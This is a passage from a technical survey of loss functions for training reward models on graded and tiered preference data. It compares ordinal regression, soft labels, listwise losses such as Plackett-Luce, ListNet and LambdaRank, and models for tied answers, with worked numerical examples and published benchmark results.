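| Bradley-Terry with a modified logarithm | 92.9 |
| Squared distance of the gap from a fixed margin | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy on single answers | 87.6 |

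The top five losses scored within half a point of each other. Removing training pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark raised the plain version's score by half a point, to 94.3, and more careful data selection later raised it to 96.8. The choice of data therefore mattered more than the choice among these five losses.

This test used the same margin for every pair, so the results don't show whether margins based on tiers would help. The same target gap for every pair can't fit three tiers, because if a is m above b and b is m above d, then a is 2m above d.

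### Learning the thresholds from data

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces hand-chosen margins with ordinal regression on score differences. The learned cut points, which the paper calls thresholds, separate labels for how strongly one answer is preferred over the other.

Suppose the labels are "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better", and the learned thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Their negatives serve for pairs in which the other answer is preferred, and a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie. For a and d, the score gap Δ = 2 takes the place of a single answer's score, which gives

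- significantly better: σ(2 − 3) = 0.27,
- better: σ(2 − 1.5) − σ(2 − 3) = 0.35,
- slightly better: σ(2 − 0.5) − σ(2 − 1.5) = 0.20,
- a tie: 0.11, and
- some preference for d: 0.08.

The paper tests pairwise versions of the two ordinal losses described earlier. If the rater chose "better" and the model gave that label a probability of 0.35, the cumulative-link loss, which the paper calls the negative log-likelihood, is −log 0.35 = 1.04. The all-threshold loss, summed over the six thresholds, is 1.10. With either loss, the model can learn how much larger the score gap must be for "significantly better" than for "better", whether twice as large or ten times.

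Neither loss solves the problem of scale by itself. The paper proves that if the scores and thresholds fit every label, multiplying both by any number above 1 reduces the loss. It therefore adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. This also keeps the scores bounded, because they have to fit between the thresholds. With λ = 0, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. With λ = 0.1, they eventually settled, but only after a series of sudden jumps. The reward model was unreliable during these jumps, and the researchers excluded the versions saved then.

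The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people rated pairs of answers from −3 to +3. This gives each method six results on each of two benchmarks. The table shows the average of those six results for each benchmark, and how many times each method had the best overall score across the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

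| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Times best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Weight | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Log-likelihood, separate thresholds | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold loss, separate thresholds | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |

The symmetric ordinal method, which uses the same thresholds for both directions of preference, does best overall. It beats the strongest hand-tuned method by 1.0 points on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench, though each setting was run with only one random seed. The other two ordinal methods are no better than margins or weights. Learned thresholds seem to help when symmetry keeps their number small, but the results don't show a general advantage for ordinal regression.

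The symmetric ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. The average score gap in the wrongly ordered pairs was also 87% smaller, at 0.50 instead of 3.83. The paper takes this as a sign that the ordinal model errs mainly on close calls. But part of the difference in gaps must come from scale, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average gap to 0.50 without correcting any of its errors.

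Predicting the strength of a preference is a better test of the method. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric model chose the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Among models trained with margins, weights or soft labels and fitted with thresholds afterwards, the best reached 16.1% and 48.7%, so learning the scores and thresholds together matters. Even so, the symmetric model's exact accuracy on its training data was 60.2%, about twice as high as on new pairs.

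To use this method with quality tiers, a developer could label each pair with the number of tiers between its answers, so that a over d becomes a 2. But a single threshold for "one tier apart" assumes that the step from poor to fair is as large as the step from good to excellent. Ordinal regression on single answers does not need that assumption.

### Graded comparisons as less noisy labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues use the soft-label loss to explain why strength labels should help. They assume that the labels are right on average, so that if 80% of people would prefer the first answer, the numerical labels for that pair average 0.8, whatever options the annotators have. To make this assumption more plausible, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

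For the 80% pair, a rater who can only say "better" or "worse" produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise, so the label has a variance of 0.16. If the rater can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, the same average could come from a 1 with probability 0.6 and a tie with probability 0.4, which has a variance of 0.06. Because the loss is linear in the label, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but the less variable labels give the model less noise to fit when data is limited.

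Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. Under their assumption, the complexity with graded labels is never higher than with binary ones, and it is lowest when the label is the true preference probability. The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

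They tested this by using a 27-billion-parameter reward model to simulate raters, then training two small models on its labels. The figures are accuracy on RewardBench, which was not in the training data.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

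Most of the gain came from adding the tie. Accuracy barely changed on held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. The simulated labels were also designed to be correct on average, but human labels may not be. If people call an answer "slightly better" when 95% of the population would prefer it, the soft label pulls the scores too close together.

### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate preference probabilities. If the model is used to pick the best answer, any scores that put the answers in the right order are enough. They call this property order consistency, meaning that the truly better of two answers always gets the higher score. They also prove that if annotators are usually right, a model that reproduces their choices almost perfectly will mostly agree with the true order.

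Both the Bradley-Terry loss and an ordinary classifier can achieve order consistency. For the classifier, each comparison becomes two training examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser 0. The classifier takes a prompt and one answer and predicts whether that answer won. Its log-odds are the answer's score.

In the four-answer example, a wins all three of its comparisons, b and c win one of two, and d loses all three. A perfect classifier would predict win rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are in the right order. But win rates depend on the opponents. If the data compared b only with d, b would also have a win rate of 1. The method therefore works best when the opponents are chosen at random.

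Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using small models that took a language model's internal representation of the text as input. Each reward model chose the best of 500 answers, and a separate reward model, which had also been used to simulate the annotators, scored the choice. The classifiers generally did better and were more robust to wrong labels, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

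The single-answer cross-entropy in *Skywork-Reward* is the same kind of classifier, and it scored 6.2 points below Bradley-Terry. Clean labels may explain part of the difference, since the dataset was carefully filtered. The tests also differed, as RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy. The classifier's weakness was almost entirely in ordinary chat, where it scored 74.9 and Bradley-Terry scored 95.8. On safety questions, where a good answer can often be recognised without seeing an alternative, it scored 94.0 and beat Bradley-Terry by two points.

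Order consistency is enough for best-of-N selection but not for reinforcement learning, where the distances between scores also matter. Whitfill and Slocum's proof applies here too, since it shows that order alone can't always determine which policy is better.

### Judges that learn from pairs but score single answers

Generative judges can also learn from pairs. *IRPM* trains a judge that reads one answer at a time, writes a critique and gives a score, so it doesn't need to compare every pair of candidates. For each training pair, the judge produces several critiques and scores for the preferred answer and several for the rejected one. The reward for each of the preferred answer's scores is the average of σ(gap) over all the rejected answer's scores, which estimates the Bradley-Terry probability from samples.

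The researchers dropped human comparisons labelled "slightly better" or weaker and trained the judge on the remaining ones, about 21,000 in total. It beat earlier single-answer judges by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks and came close to the best pairwise judges. Its training signal is purely relative, as it is for the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model trained on pairs alone.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, but its judge also writes criteria suited to each prompt. The paper compares these judges with Bradley-Terry models trained on the same data and built on the same language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The Bradley-Terry models scored higher on RewardBench, by 86.3 to 84.3 with the 8B model and 89.9 to 87.2 with the 14B. The judges scored higher on RM-Bench, by 78.7 to 70.3 and 80.3 to 70.9, and did better in 18 of 20 best-of-8 comparisons. However,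 Qwen3-8B scored 71.0 on RM-Bench as a judge before this training, slightly more than the trained Bradley-Terry model. Much of the judges' lead on that benchmark may therefore come from writing out an assessment rather than from learning better from pairs.

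## The case for ranking the whole set at once

Supporters of listwise losses argue that training on a whole candidate set suits the way developers use reward models. In best-of-N selection and GRPO, an answer's score matters only relative to the scores of all the other answers in the group. *Learning to Rank* (2007), which introduced the listwise loss ListNet, similarly argues that the task in web search is to order a list, which training on separate pairs ignores.

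A listwise loss can also take positions into account and concentrate on the best answers. The Bradley-Terry loss gives "c over d" the same importance as "a over b", although the order of two poor answers doesn't matter when a system returns only one answer. Bruch (2019), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, cites abundant evidence from web search that listwise methods beat pairwise ones on measures such as NDCG.

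Finally, one set of labels constrains all the scores jointly. How strongly training lowers one answer's score depends on the scores of all the other candidates, as the formulas below show.

### Plackett-Luce: a ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. A rater picks the best candidate, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one remains. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the ranked answers have scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

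P = Πₖ exp(sₖ) / [exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(sₙ)].

In the four-answer example, the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1.649 and 1. For the strict order a, b, c, d:

| Choice | Probability | Loss (minus its logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| a from a, b, c and d | 7.389/12.756 = 0.5793 | 0.546 |
| b from b, c and d | 2.718/5.367 = 0.5065 | 0.680 |
| c from c and d | 1.649/2.649 = 0.6225 | 0.474 |
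| Whole order | 0.183 | 1.700 |

*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) turned this likelihood into a training loss called ListMLE. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that, for reward models, this loss gives more precise estimates than splitting each ranking into pairs, given enough data.

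With only two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. If a rater perceives each answer's quality as its score plus random Gumbel noise, and sorts the answers by perceived quality, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so each pair also follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores.

The slope of the loss shows which way training would push each score, and how strongly: up for answers a (0.421) and b (0.280), and down for c (0.059) and d (0.642). The pairwise loss left b where it was and moved c up towards it. Here they move apart because the strict order puts b above c, although the grades do not. Xia and colleagues met the same problem in search data with three relevance levels, and picked one of the permitted orders at random for each query.

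### InfoNCE: only the first choice

Suppose the label identifies only the best answer. Then only the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula remains, and the loss is

L = −log [exp(s_a) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)] = −log 0.579 = 0.546.

This is the InfoNCE contrastive loss with one preferred answer. The fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Training lowers the score of each other answer, with a gradient equal in size to that answer's share: 0.213 for b, 0.129 for c and 0.078 for d.

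If the model raised d's score from 0 to 2, d's share would rise to 0.386 and the gradient on b's score would fall to 0.142. Training would then focus on lowering d's score, because d would be closer to a in score than b. In the pairwise loss, the gradient on b's score from the pair "a over b" would stay at 0.269 regardless of d's score.

InfoNCE does not depend on the order of the remaining answers, so swapping the scores of b and d leaves the loss at 0.546. With the current scores, training pushes b down nearly three times as hard as d, although b is the better answer. A model trained this way could be good at best-of-N selection and still score the other answers inaccurately.

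Still, most of the benefit may come from knowing which candidate is best. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on groups of images scored by an existing reward model. They tested a version of their listwise loss, Diffusion LAIR, that distinguished only the best image in each group from the rest. The generator's average score on a separate reward model rose from 0.165 before training to 0.780, compared with 0.811 when the loss used all the scores, so this version achieved about 95% of the gain. The proportion could be quite different for a reward model trained on human grades, because this experiment trained a generator directly and used labels from a model.

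### ListNet: matching the spacing of the labels

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, object that losses based on order alone ignore how far apart the labels are. Three answers labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce exactly the same loss as three labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. ListNet avoids this by turning both the labels and the scores into shares and comparing them. The original idea was to compare probabilities for every possible order of the list, but ten answers have 3,628,800 orders. The version in common use compares only each answer's probability of coming first:

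pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ), qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

The slope of this loss with respect to sᵢ is qᵢ − pᵢ, so training stops when every predicted share equals its target. Taking logarithms of qᵢ = pᵢ gives

sᵢ = gᵢ + C, where C = log [Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)].

C is the same for every answer to the prompt, so at the optimum each predicted score is the label plus a constant, and the gaps between scores equal the gaps between labels. In the example, the targets are 0.534, 0.197, 0.197 and 0.072. Answer c's current share is 0.129, so training raises c's score until it equals b's.

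ListNet therefore uses the size of the gaps between grades as well as their order. If a developer numbers the tiers 0, 1 and 5, the model learns to score a top-tier answer four points above a middle-tier one. This makes ListNet closely related to squared-error regression. Lowering every grade for a prompt by one point doesn't change ListNet's target, but widening the gaps between grades does.

ListNet also gives more weight to the top answers. For small errors, the loss exceeds its minimum by about half the variance of the score errors, with each answer weighted by its target share. An error in a's score alone adds 3.7 times as much loss as an equal error in d's alone.

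The spacing depends on how the labels become shares, and researchers do this in different ways. Liu, Qin and colleagues divide each label by the sum of the labels. Bruch uses 2^grade − γ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For grades of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the optimal gaps are quite different:

| Method | Target shares | Gap from a to b | Gap from b to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials (original ListNet) | 0.534, 0.197, 0.197, 0.072 | 1 | 1 |
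| Labels divided by their sum | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.69 | Unlimited |
| Bruch, γ = 0 | 0.444, 0.222, 0.222, 0.111 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bruch, γ = 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 1.10 | Unlimited |

A target share of zero has no matching finite score, so training keeps pushing d's score down.

The original ListNet has a different problem when labels lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the data of Bailleux and colleagues. Labels of 0.92, 0.71, 0.58, 0.32 and 0.14 give target shares of 0.283, 0.230, 0.202, 0.155 and 0.130, not far from the 0.2 each that five identical labels would give. A model that gives all five answers the same score has a loss of 1.609, while a perfect model has 1.573. The perfect model still reproduces the labels' spacing exactly, but its loss is only 0.037 lower, a difference that noise in the data can easily obscure.

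Dividing the labels by a temperature of 0.2 before the softmax would raise the top share to 0.624 and the possible improvement to 0.572. It would also make the optimal score gaps five times as wide, so the developer would in effect choose the spread of the scores by hand.

### LambdaRank and ApproxNDCG: bringing NDCG into training

Gradient descent can't optimize NDCG directly, even when NDCG is the measure of success, because NDCG depends only on the order of the scores. A small change to one score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

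**LambdaRank** multiplies the ordinary pairwise gradient by how much NDCG would change if the two answers swapped places. The table uses NDCG with gains of 2^grade − 1, which are 3, 1, 1 and 0 here.

| Pair | Pairwise push | Change in NDCG after a swap | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.269 | 0.179 | 0.048 |
| a over c | 0.182 | 0.242 | 0.044 |
| a over d | 0.119 | 0.413 | 0.049 |
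| b over d | 0.269 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| c over d | 0.378 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

The pair c over d gets the strongest push in the Bradley-Terry loss and the weakest here. The three pairs that include a account for 47% of the total push without the weights and 88% with them. The method compares answers in pairs, but the weights depend on each answer's position in the model's current ranking of the whole list, so they change as that ranking changes.

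LambdaRank specifies the gradients for the scores without first defining a loss, which makes it hard to analyse. Liu, Qin and colleagues use a later version, LambdaLoss, which multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a similar weight. Bruch studied LambdaMART, which combines LambdaRank's gradients with decision trees, and derived an upper bound on the gradients' total magnitude that grows with the square of the list's length. For a softmax loss, the total never exceeds 2. Bruch therefore suspects that LambdaMART is more sensitive to noise, though a higher bound doesn't mean that the actual gradients are larger.

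**ApproxNDCG** changes the measure itself. An answer's position is 1 plus the number of answers that score higher. ApproxNDCG replaces this count with a smooth approximation,

positionᵢ ≈ 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ((sⱼ − sᵢ)/T),

and puts the result into the NDCG formula. With T = 1, the approximate positions in the example are 1.57, 2.38, 2.82 and 3.23, and the smooth NDCG is 0.80. With T = 0.1, the positions are almost exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the smooth NDCG is 1.00, which is the true value. But a small T also brings back the flat slope that the method was meant to avoid, so the developer has to trade accuracy against a usable training signal.

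### Which losses are consistent with NDCG?

A loss is consistent with a measure if, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising the loss also achieves the best possible value of the measure. Xia and colleagues proved that ListMLE and ListNet are both consistent if the data meet a condition about how likely different orders are. However, their measure was whether the entire order is correct, so swapping the two worst answers in a list of ten is as bad as reversing the whole list. They left measures that weigh mistakes by position to later research.

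Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, proved that several common listwise losses are inconsistent with NDCG. Two answers are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose every rater gives answer p a 1, while 60% give answer q a 2 and the rest give it a 0. ListNet's average target for q is

0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.546,

so the trained model ranks q first. But NDCG, with the grades as gains, averages 0.916 across raters if p comes first and only 0.852 if q does. Putting p first costs little when q deserves a 2, because NDCG is still 0.86. Putting q first when it deserves a 0 reduces NDCG to 0.63.

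Listwise losses, the Bradley-Terry loss and squared error all rank q first. Bradley-Terry does so because 60% of raters prefer q, and squared error because q's average grade is 1.2.

The remedy is to divide each rater's grades by the DCG of the best possible order, the number that normalises NDCG. The normalised grades average 0.628 for p and 0.456 for q, and sorting by these averages always gives the highest expected NDCG. Squared-error regression estimates averages, so it becomes consistent with NDCG when trained on the normalised grades. The loss is pointwise, but calculating its labels requires the whole candidate set.

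*A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) summarises a more general result from Ravikumar and colleagues. Under a slightly stricter definition of consistency, every loss consistent with NDCG must be a Bregman distance, a family that includes squared error. *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision* (Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues) shows that suitably standardised labels can make a wider class of losses consistent with measures of this kind.

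Theory gives NDCG one advantage over pairwise accuracy as a training goal. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, no convex loss can be consistent with the number of wrongly ordered pairs. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one, which makes the loss easier to minimise reliably.

In experiments on real datasets, Ravikumar and colleagues found that making losses consistent with NDCG improved the rankings. The benefit may be smaller for tiered reward data, because most prompts have just one set of labels. Bruch points out that the inconsistency disappears if each list has only one possible set of labels, because there is no disagreement to average over. But a reward model also has to generalise across similar prompts, and if their labels conflict, it averages over them much as it would over conflicting raters.

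Bruch also proved that the softmax loss with 2^grade − γ targets gives a lower bound on NDCG. The bound is weak, at least on short lists. In the example with γ = 0, even the lowest possible loss guarantees only an NDCG above about 0.04, and the completely reversed order scores 0.59.

### Losses with and without a finite optimum

Multiplying all the example's scores by the same number, which steadily reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, has opposite effects on different listwise losses:

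| Scores multiplied by | Plackett-Luce | InfoNCE | ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.700 | 0.546 | 1.182 |
| 2 | 0.906 | 0.185 | 1.458 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.007 | 3.188 |
| 10 | 0.014 | <0.001 | 6.362 |

With consistent labels, Plackett-Luce and InfoNCE have no finite optimum, like the Bradley-Terry loss. ApproxNDCG also keeps improving as the scores are scaled up, since multiplying them by ten has the same effect as reducing T from 1 to 0.1. ListNet's loss, by contrast, rises once the gaps between scores exceed those between the labels.

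Xia and colleagues consider ListNet's finite optimum a flaw because the loss penalises a model for being very confident about a correct order. They also showed that the choice of label values can affect results. They generated lists of 15 items with a known order and tried five ways of converting positions into numerical labels. ListNet got the entire order right in 77% to 92% of test lists, depending on the conversion. ListMLE, which needs no conversion, did so in 92%. However, on a less demanding measure, ListNet scored at least 0.995 with every conversion.

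Wang, Ermon and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that without a finite target, one noisy comparison can push an answer's score far down even if the answer is strong relative to the rest of its group. Diffusion LAIR converts the labels into softmax shares pᵢ and subtracts the average share, so that wᵢ = pᵢ − 1/N for a group of N. It then minimises

L = −Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + (λ/N) Σᵢ sᵢ².

The first term raises scores with positive weights and lowers the others, while the second penalises large scores. Setting the slope to zero gives the optimal scores, sᵢ = N·wᵢ/(2λ). For grades 2, 1, 1 and 0, with λ and the temperature both set to 1, these are 0.57, −0.11, −0.11 and −0.36. The gap between the top and middle tiers is 2.7 times the gap between the middle and bottom tiers, although the grades are evenly spaced.

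The finite optimum comes from the penalty, and a developer could add the same penalty to a Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce loss. The argument is therefore a stronger case for limiting the scores than for using the whole list.

The stronger evidence for Diffusion LAIR comes from a test of whether the size of the gaps between scores matters. When Wang, Ermon and colleagues replaced the label scores with evenly spaced values in the same order, the generator's average score fell from 0.811 to 0.579, well below the 0.780 achieved by knowing only the best image. The original gaps helped, but they came from a reward model that produces continuous scores. With four or five tiers, the gaps usually depend on arbitrary numbers assigned to the grades, so Xia and colleagues' objection is stronger.

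### Listwise losses do not learn an absolute scale

None of the listwise losses above teaches the model an absolute reward scale, even though a listwise loss uses all the scores for a prompt at once. In the Plackett-Luce formula, adding a constant k to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by exp(k), which cancels out. Scores of 12, 11, 10.5 and 10 therefore have the same loss of 1.700 as 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes this invariance. To get a unique solution, Zhu and colleagues have to add a condition that the model's parameters sum to zero.

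As in pairwise training, the constant added to the scores can differ between prompts, so no single threshold works for all of them. InfoNCE and ListNet have the same limitation because they also use a softmax. LambdaRank and ApproxNDCG have it too, because they depend only on score differences and positions.

ListNet comes closer to an absolute scale because it fixes the size of the gaps. If graders use the tiers consistently, a score gap of 2 means a difference of two tiers on every prompt, but the loss still doesn't determine whether the two answers are "excellent" and "fair" or "good" and "poor". Diffusion LAIR fixes the level, but only by making each group's optimal scores add up to zero. If all the answers in a group are equal in quality, they all get a score of 0, whether they are excellent or terrible.

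A fixed zero point has to come from outside the comparisons. *ResponseRank* uses Plackett-Luce rankings to order comparisons by strength, and adds an artificial item with a score of 0 to each ranking. A developer using quality tiers could similarly place an artificial item between the acceptable and unacceptable answers to every prompt. If the item came between c and d in the example, the loss for the current scores would be 2.96, and adding 10 to the scores of all four real answers would raise it to 11.70. A score above 0 would then indicate an acceptable answer on any prompt, but only if raters drew the line in the same place each time. Pointwise losses also depend on this kind of absolute judgement.

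## Contrastive and ranking losses for tiers that contain ties

Quality tiers order groups of answers, not individual ones, but the strict Plackett-Luce loss needs a complete order. In the four-answer example, a developer who uses it must therefore put b and c, which share the middle tier, in an arbitrary order. The choice affects training:

| Order used | Loss | Push on b | Push on c |
|---|---|---|---|
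| a, b, c, d | 1.700 | 0.280 up | 0.059 down |
| a, c, b, d | 2.040 | 0.451 down | 0.564 up |

A random choice therefore decides whether training raises or lowers b's score. If the developer draws a new order on each pass through the data, the conflicting updates partly cancel and mostly add noise. A fixed order can do more harm. If the data file always lists one language model's answers first and sorting keeps that order within each tier, the reward model may learn to give that model's style higher scores.

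Another shortcut is InfoNCE with a as the only positive, which pushes b down harder than d. Leaving b and c out of the negatives avoids this, but then they have no effect on training. *Cascading Circle Loss* (2026), a paper on legal document search, brings the middle grades back in by comparing each grade with the next one down. Each comparison raises the better item's score and lowers the worse one's, so items in a middle grade are pushed both up and down. The comparisons are weighted by 2^grade − 1, using the better item's grade. In our example, comparing a with b and c would count three times as much as comparing b and c with d.

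### Partitioned preference: adding up the possible orders

Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, keep the Plackett-Luce model but don't invent an order. A partitioned preference divides the items into groups S₁, S₂, …, S_M. Every item in one group ranks above every item in the next, and the order inside each group is unknown. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strict orders that fit:

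P(S₁ ≻ S₂ ≻ … ≻ S_M) = Σ P(strict order).

Two orders fit the example. The order a, b, c, d has a probability of 0.183, and a, c, b, d has 0.130, so the tiers have a probability of 0.313 and a loss of 1.162. Training on this loss pushes b down slightly (0.024) and c up (0.200), which is close to the effect of the pairwise loss.

The sum is easy to compute for two tied answers, but ten tied answers have millions of possible orders. Tiers that large can occur, for instance, when most of the 16 programs sampled for an easy coding question pass every test.

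Ma and colleagues avoid listing the orders. They first split the probability into one factor for each tier except the last, namely the probability that everything in that tier beats everything below it. For a tier A and the set B of all lower answers, this is

P(A ≻ B) = ∫₀¹ Πᵢ∈A (1 − u^exp(sᵢ − s_B)) du, where s_B = log Σⱼ∈B exp(sⱼ).

The formula relies on the Gumbel noise behind the Plackett-Luce model. Each answer's perceived quality has a Gumbel distribution centred on its score, and the highest perceived quality in B has a Gumbel distribution centred on s_B. The lower group can therefore be treated as a single answer with score s_B. Let u, between 0 and 1, be the percentile of B's highest perceived quality within its distribution. Given u, answer i falls below that quality with probability u^exp(sᵢ − s_B). The answers in A exceed it independently once u is known, so the probability that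 they all do is the product of their individual probabilities. The integral averages this product over all values of u.

For b and c above d, s_B is 0, and the integral is

∫₀¹ (1 − u^2.718)(1 − u^1.649) du = 1 − 1/3.718 − 1/2.649 + 1/5.367 = 0.540.

Multiplying by 0.579, the probability that a comes first, gives 0.313 again. For larger tiers, a computer approximates the integral numerically. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the tier's size instead of its factorial, and the bottom tier needs no integral, whatever its size.

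Ma and colleagues also tested a substitute that takes less computation, replacing each factor with a lower bound. For b and c above d, the bound is 2 × 0.506 × 0.307 = 0.311, well below the true value of 0.540. In simulations with four tiers, the full likelihood recovered the true scores more accurately than the bound or two pairwise losses. When there were few items, the bound was less accurate than even the pairwise losses.

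They then trained small neural networks to assign tags to documents, with the correct tags in the top tier and all other tags in the bottom tier. The table shows the percentage of documents for which the highest-scoring tag was correct. RankNet is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to every pair of tags from different tiers.

| Dataset | Average number of correct tags | Partitioned likelihood | Lower bound | RankNet |
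|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurlex-4K | 5.3 | 78.1 | 66.5 | 77.6 |
| Wiki10-31K | 18.6 | 86.0 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Delicious-1K | 19.0 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 64.1 |
| Delicious-200K | 75.5 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 41.9 |

The partitioned likelihood did best on this measure on every dataset, but its lead over RankNet was small on Eurlex-4K, and RankNet was slightly ahead there when more than the top tag counted. Ma and colleagues explain that splitting a small top tier into pairs loses little information. Candidate sets for reward models often contain only four to eight answers, so they are more like Eurlex-4K than the other datasets.

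### Should answers in the same tier have the same score?

The partitioned likelihood does not constrain the gap between b and c, as long as both stay above d and below a. ListNet with equal labels instead pushes the scores of b and c to the same value. A third approach treats a tie as a possible result of the comparison, with its own probability.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, build on an older model by Davidson for pairs. If αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) is an answer's strength, the three possible results for b and c have probabilities proportional to

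- α_b if b wins,
- α_c if c wins, and
- δ√(α_b α_c) if they tie.

The parameter δ controls how common ties are. With δ = 1, two answers with equal scores tie a third of the time. The probability of a tie is 0.327 at the current gap of 0.5 and falls to 0.175 at a gap of 3. Training on a recorded tie therefore pulls the two scores together, more strongly the wider the gap.

The Davidson-Luce model extends this to larger groups. The probability that a group of t answers jointly comes first is proportional to δ_t times the geometric mean of their strengths, and repeating the choice among the remaining answers gives a complete ranking with ties. However, the calculation has to include every group that might have tied. Four answers have 24 possible rankings without ties but 75 when ties are allowed, and ten answers have more than 102 million with ties allowed.

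Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modelling rankings in R* when each approach makes sense. Summing over strict orders assumes that one of them is correct but the measurement was too imprecise to reveal it. A draw in a football match, by contrast, is a real result. Quality tiers are usually closer to the imprecise measurement, since Bansal and colleagues found that people often prefer one of two equally rated answers. Forcing such answers to the same score would teach the model to ignore real differences.

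If raters compare b and c directly and call them equal, ignoring the tie wastes information. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a video reward model on comparisons that included ties. It reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable score gaps between tied videos, while a version that accounts for ties brings these gaps close to zero and keeps large gaps for clear wins.

### One contrast at each tier boundary

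InfoNCE can also be extended to tiers without a sum over orders. The basic step compares two sets of answers. Everything above a tier boundary counts as positive, everything below it as negative, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the positives' share of the softmax:

L = −log [Σ_above exp(sᵢ) / Σ_all exp(sⱼ)].

Our example has two boundaries. At the upper one, only a is positive, and the loss is 0.546, as before. At the lower one, a, b and c are all positive, and the loss is −log(11.756/12.756) = 0.082. The total is 0.628.

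This nested loss uses every tier, but a high enough score for a satisfies both contrasts on its own, because a counts as a positive at both boundaries. Scores of 10 for a, 0 for b and c, and 1 for d give a total loss of only 0.0003, although d wrongly scores above the whole middle tier.

Hoffmann, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Info Noise Contrastive Estimation*, avoid the problem by removing each tier once it has served as the positive. Their loss, RINCE, first contrasts a with b, c and d. It then drops a and contrasts b and c with d:

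−log [(2.718 + 1.649)/5.367] = 0.206.

The total is now 0.752, and the faulty scores above would have a loss of 0.86.

A similar weakness remains inside the middle tier, since one high score is enough to keep the loss low for both answers. With b at 5, c at −5 and d at 0, the lower contrast has a loss of only 0.007, even though c is far below d. Training doesn't do much to prevent this. At the current scores, the lower contrast pushes b up by 0.116 and c by only 0.070, although b already scores higher.

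Hoffmann and colleagues call this version "log-in" because it adds up the positives inside the logarithm. Their "log-out" version gives each positive its own contrast. For b and c this means

−log(2.718/3.718) − log(1.649/2.649) = 0.313 + 0.474 = 0.787,

and training now pushes c up harder than b (0.378 against 0.269). *CroPS* (2025), on searching short videos, uses the same structure under the name H-InfoNCE, in which each item competes only with items that have strictly lower labels.

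Log-out suits clean labels because it requires every answer to beat the lower tiers. Log-in tolerates answers in the wrong tier better, but it may also ignore correctly graded answers that are hard to learn. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried log-out for the top tier and log-in for the rest. They gave the upper tiers a lower softmax temperature, which concentrates training on the closest competitors.

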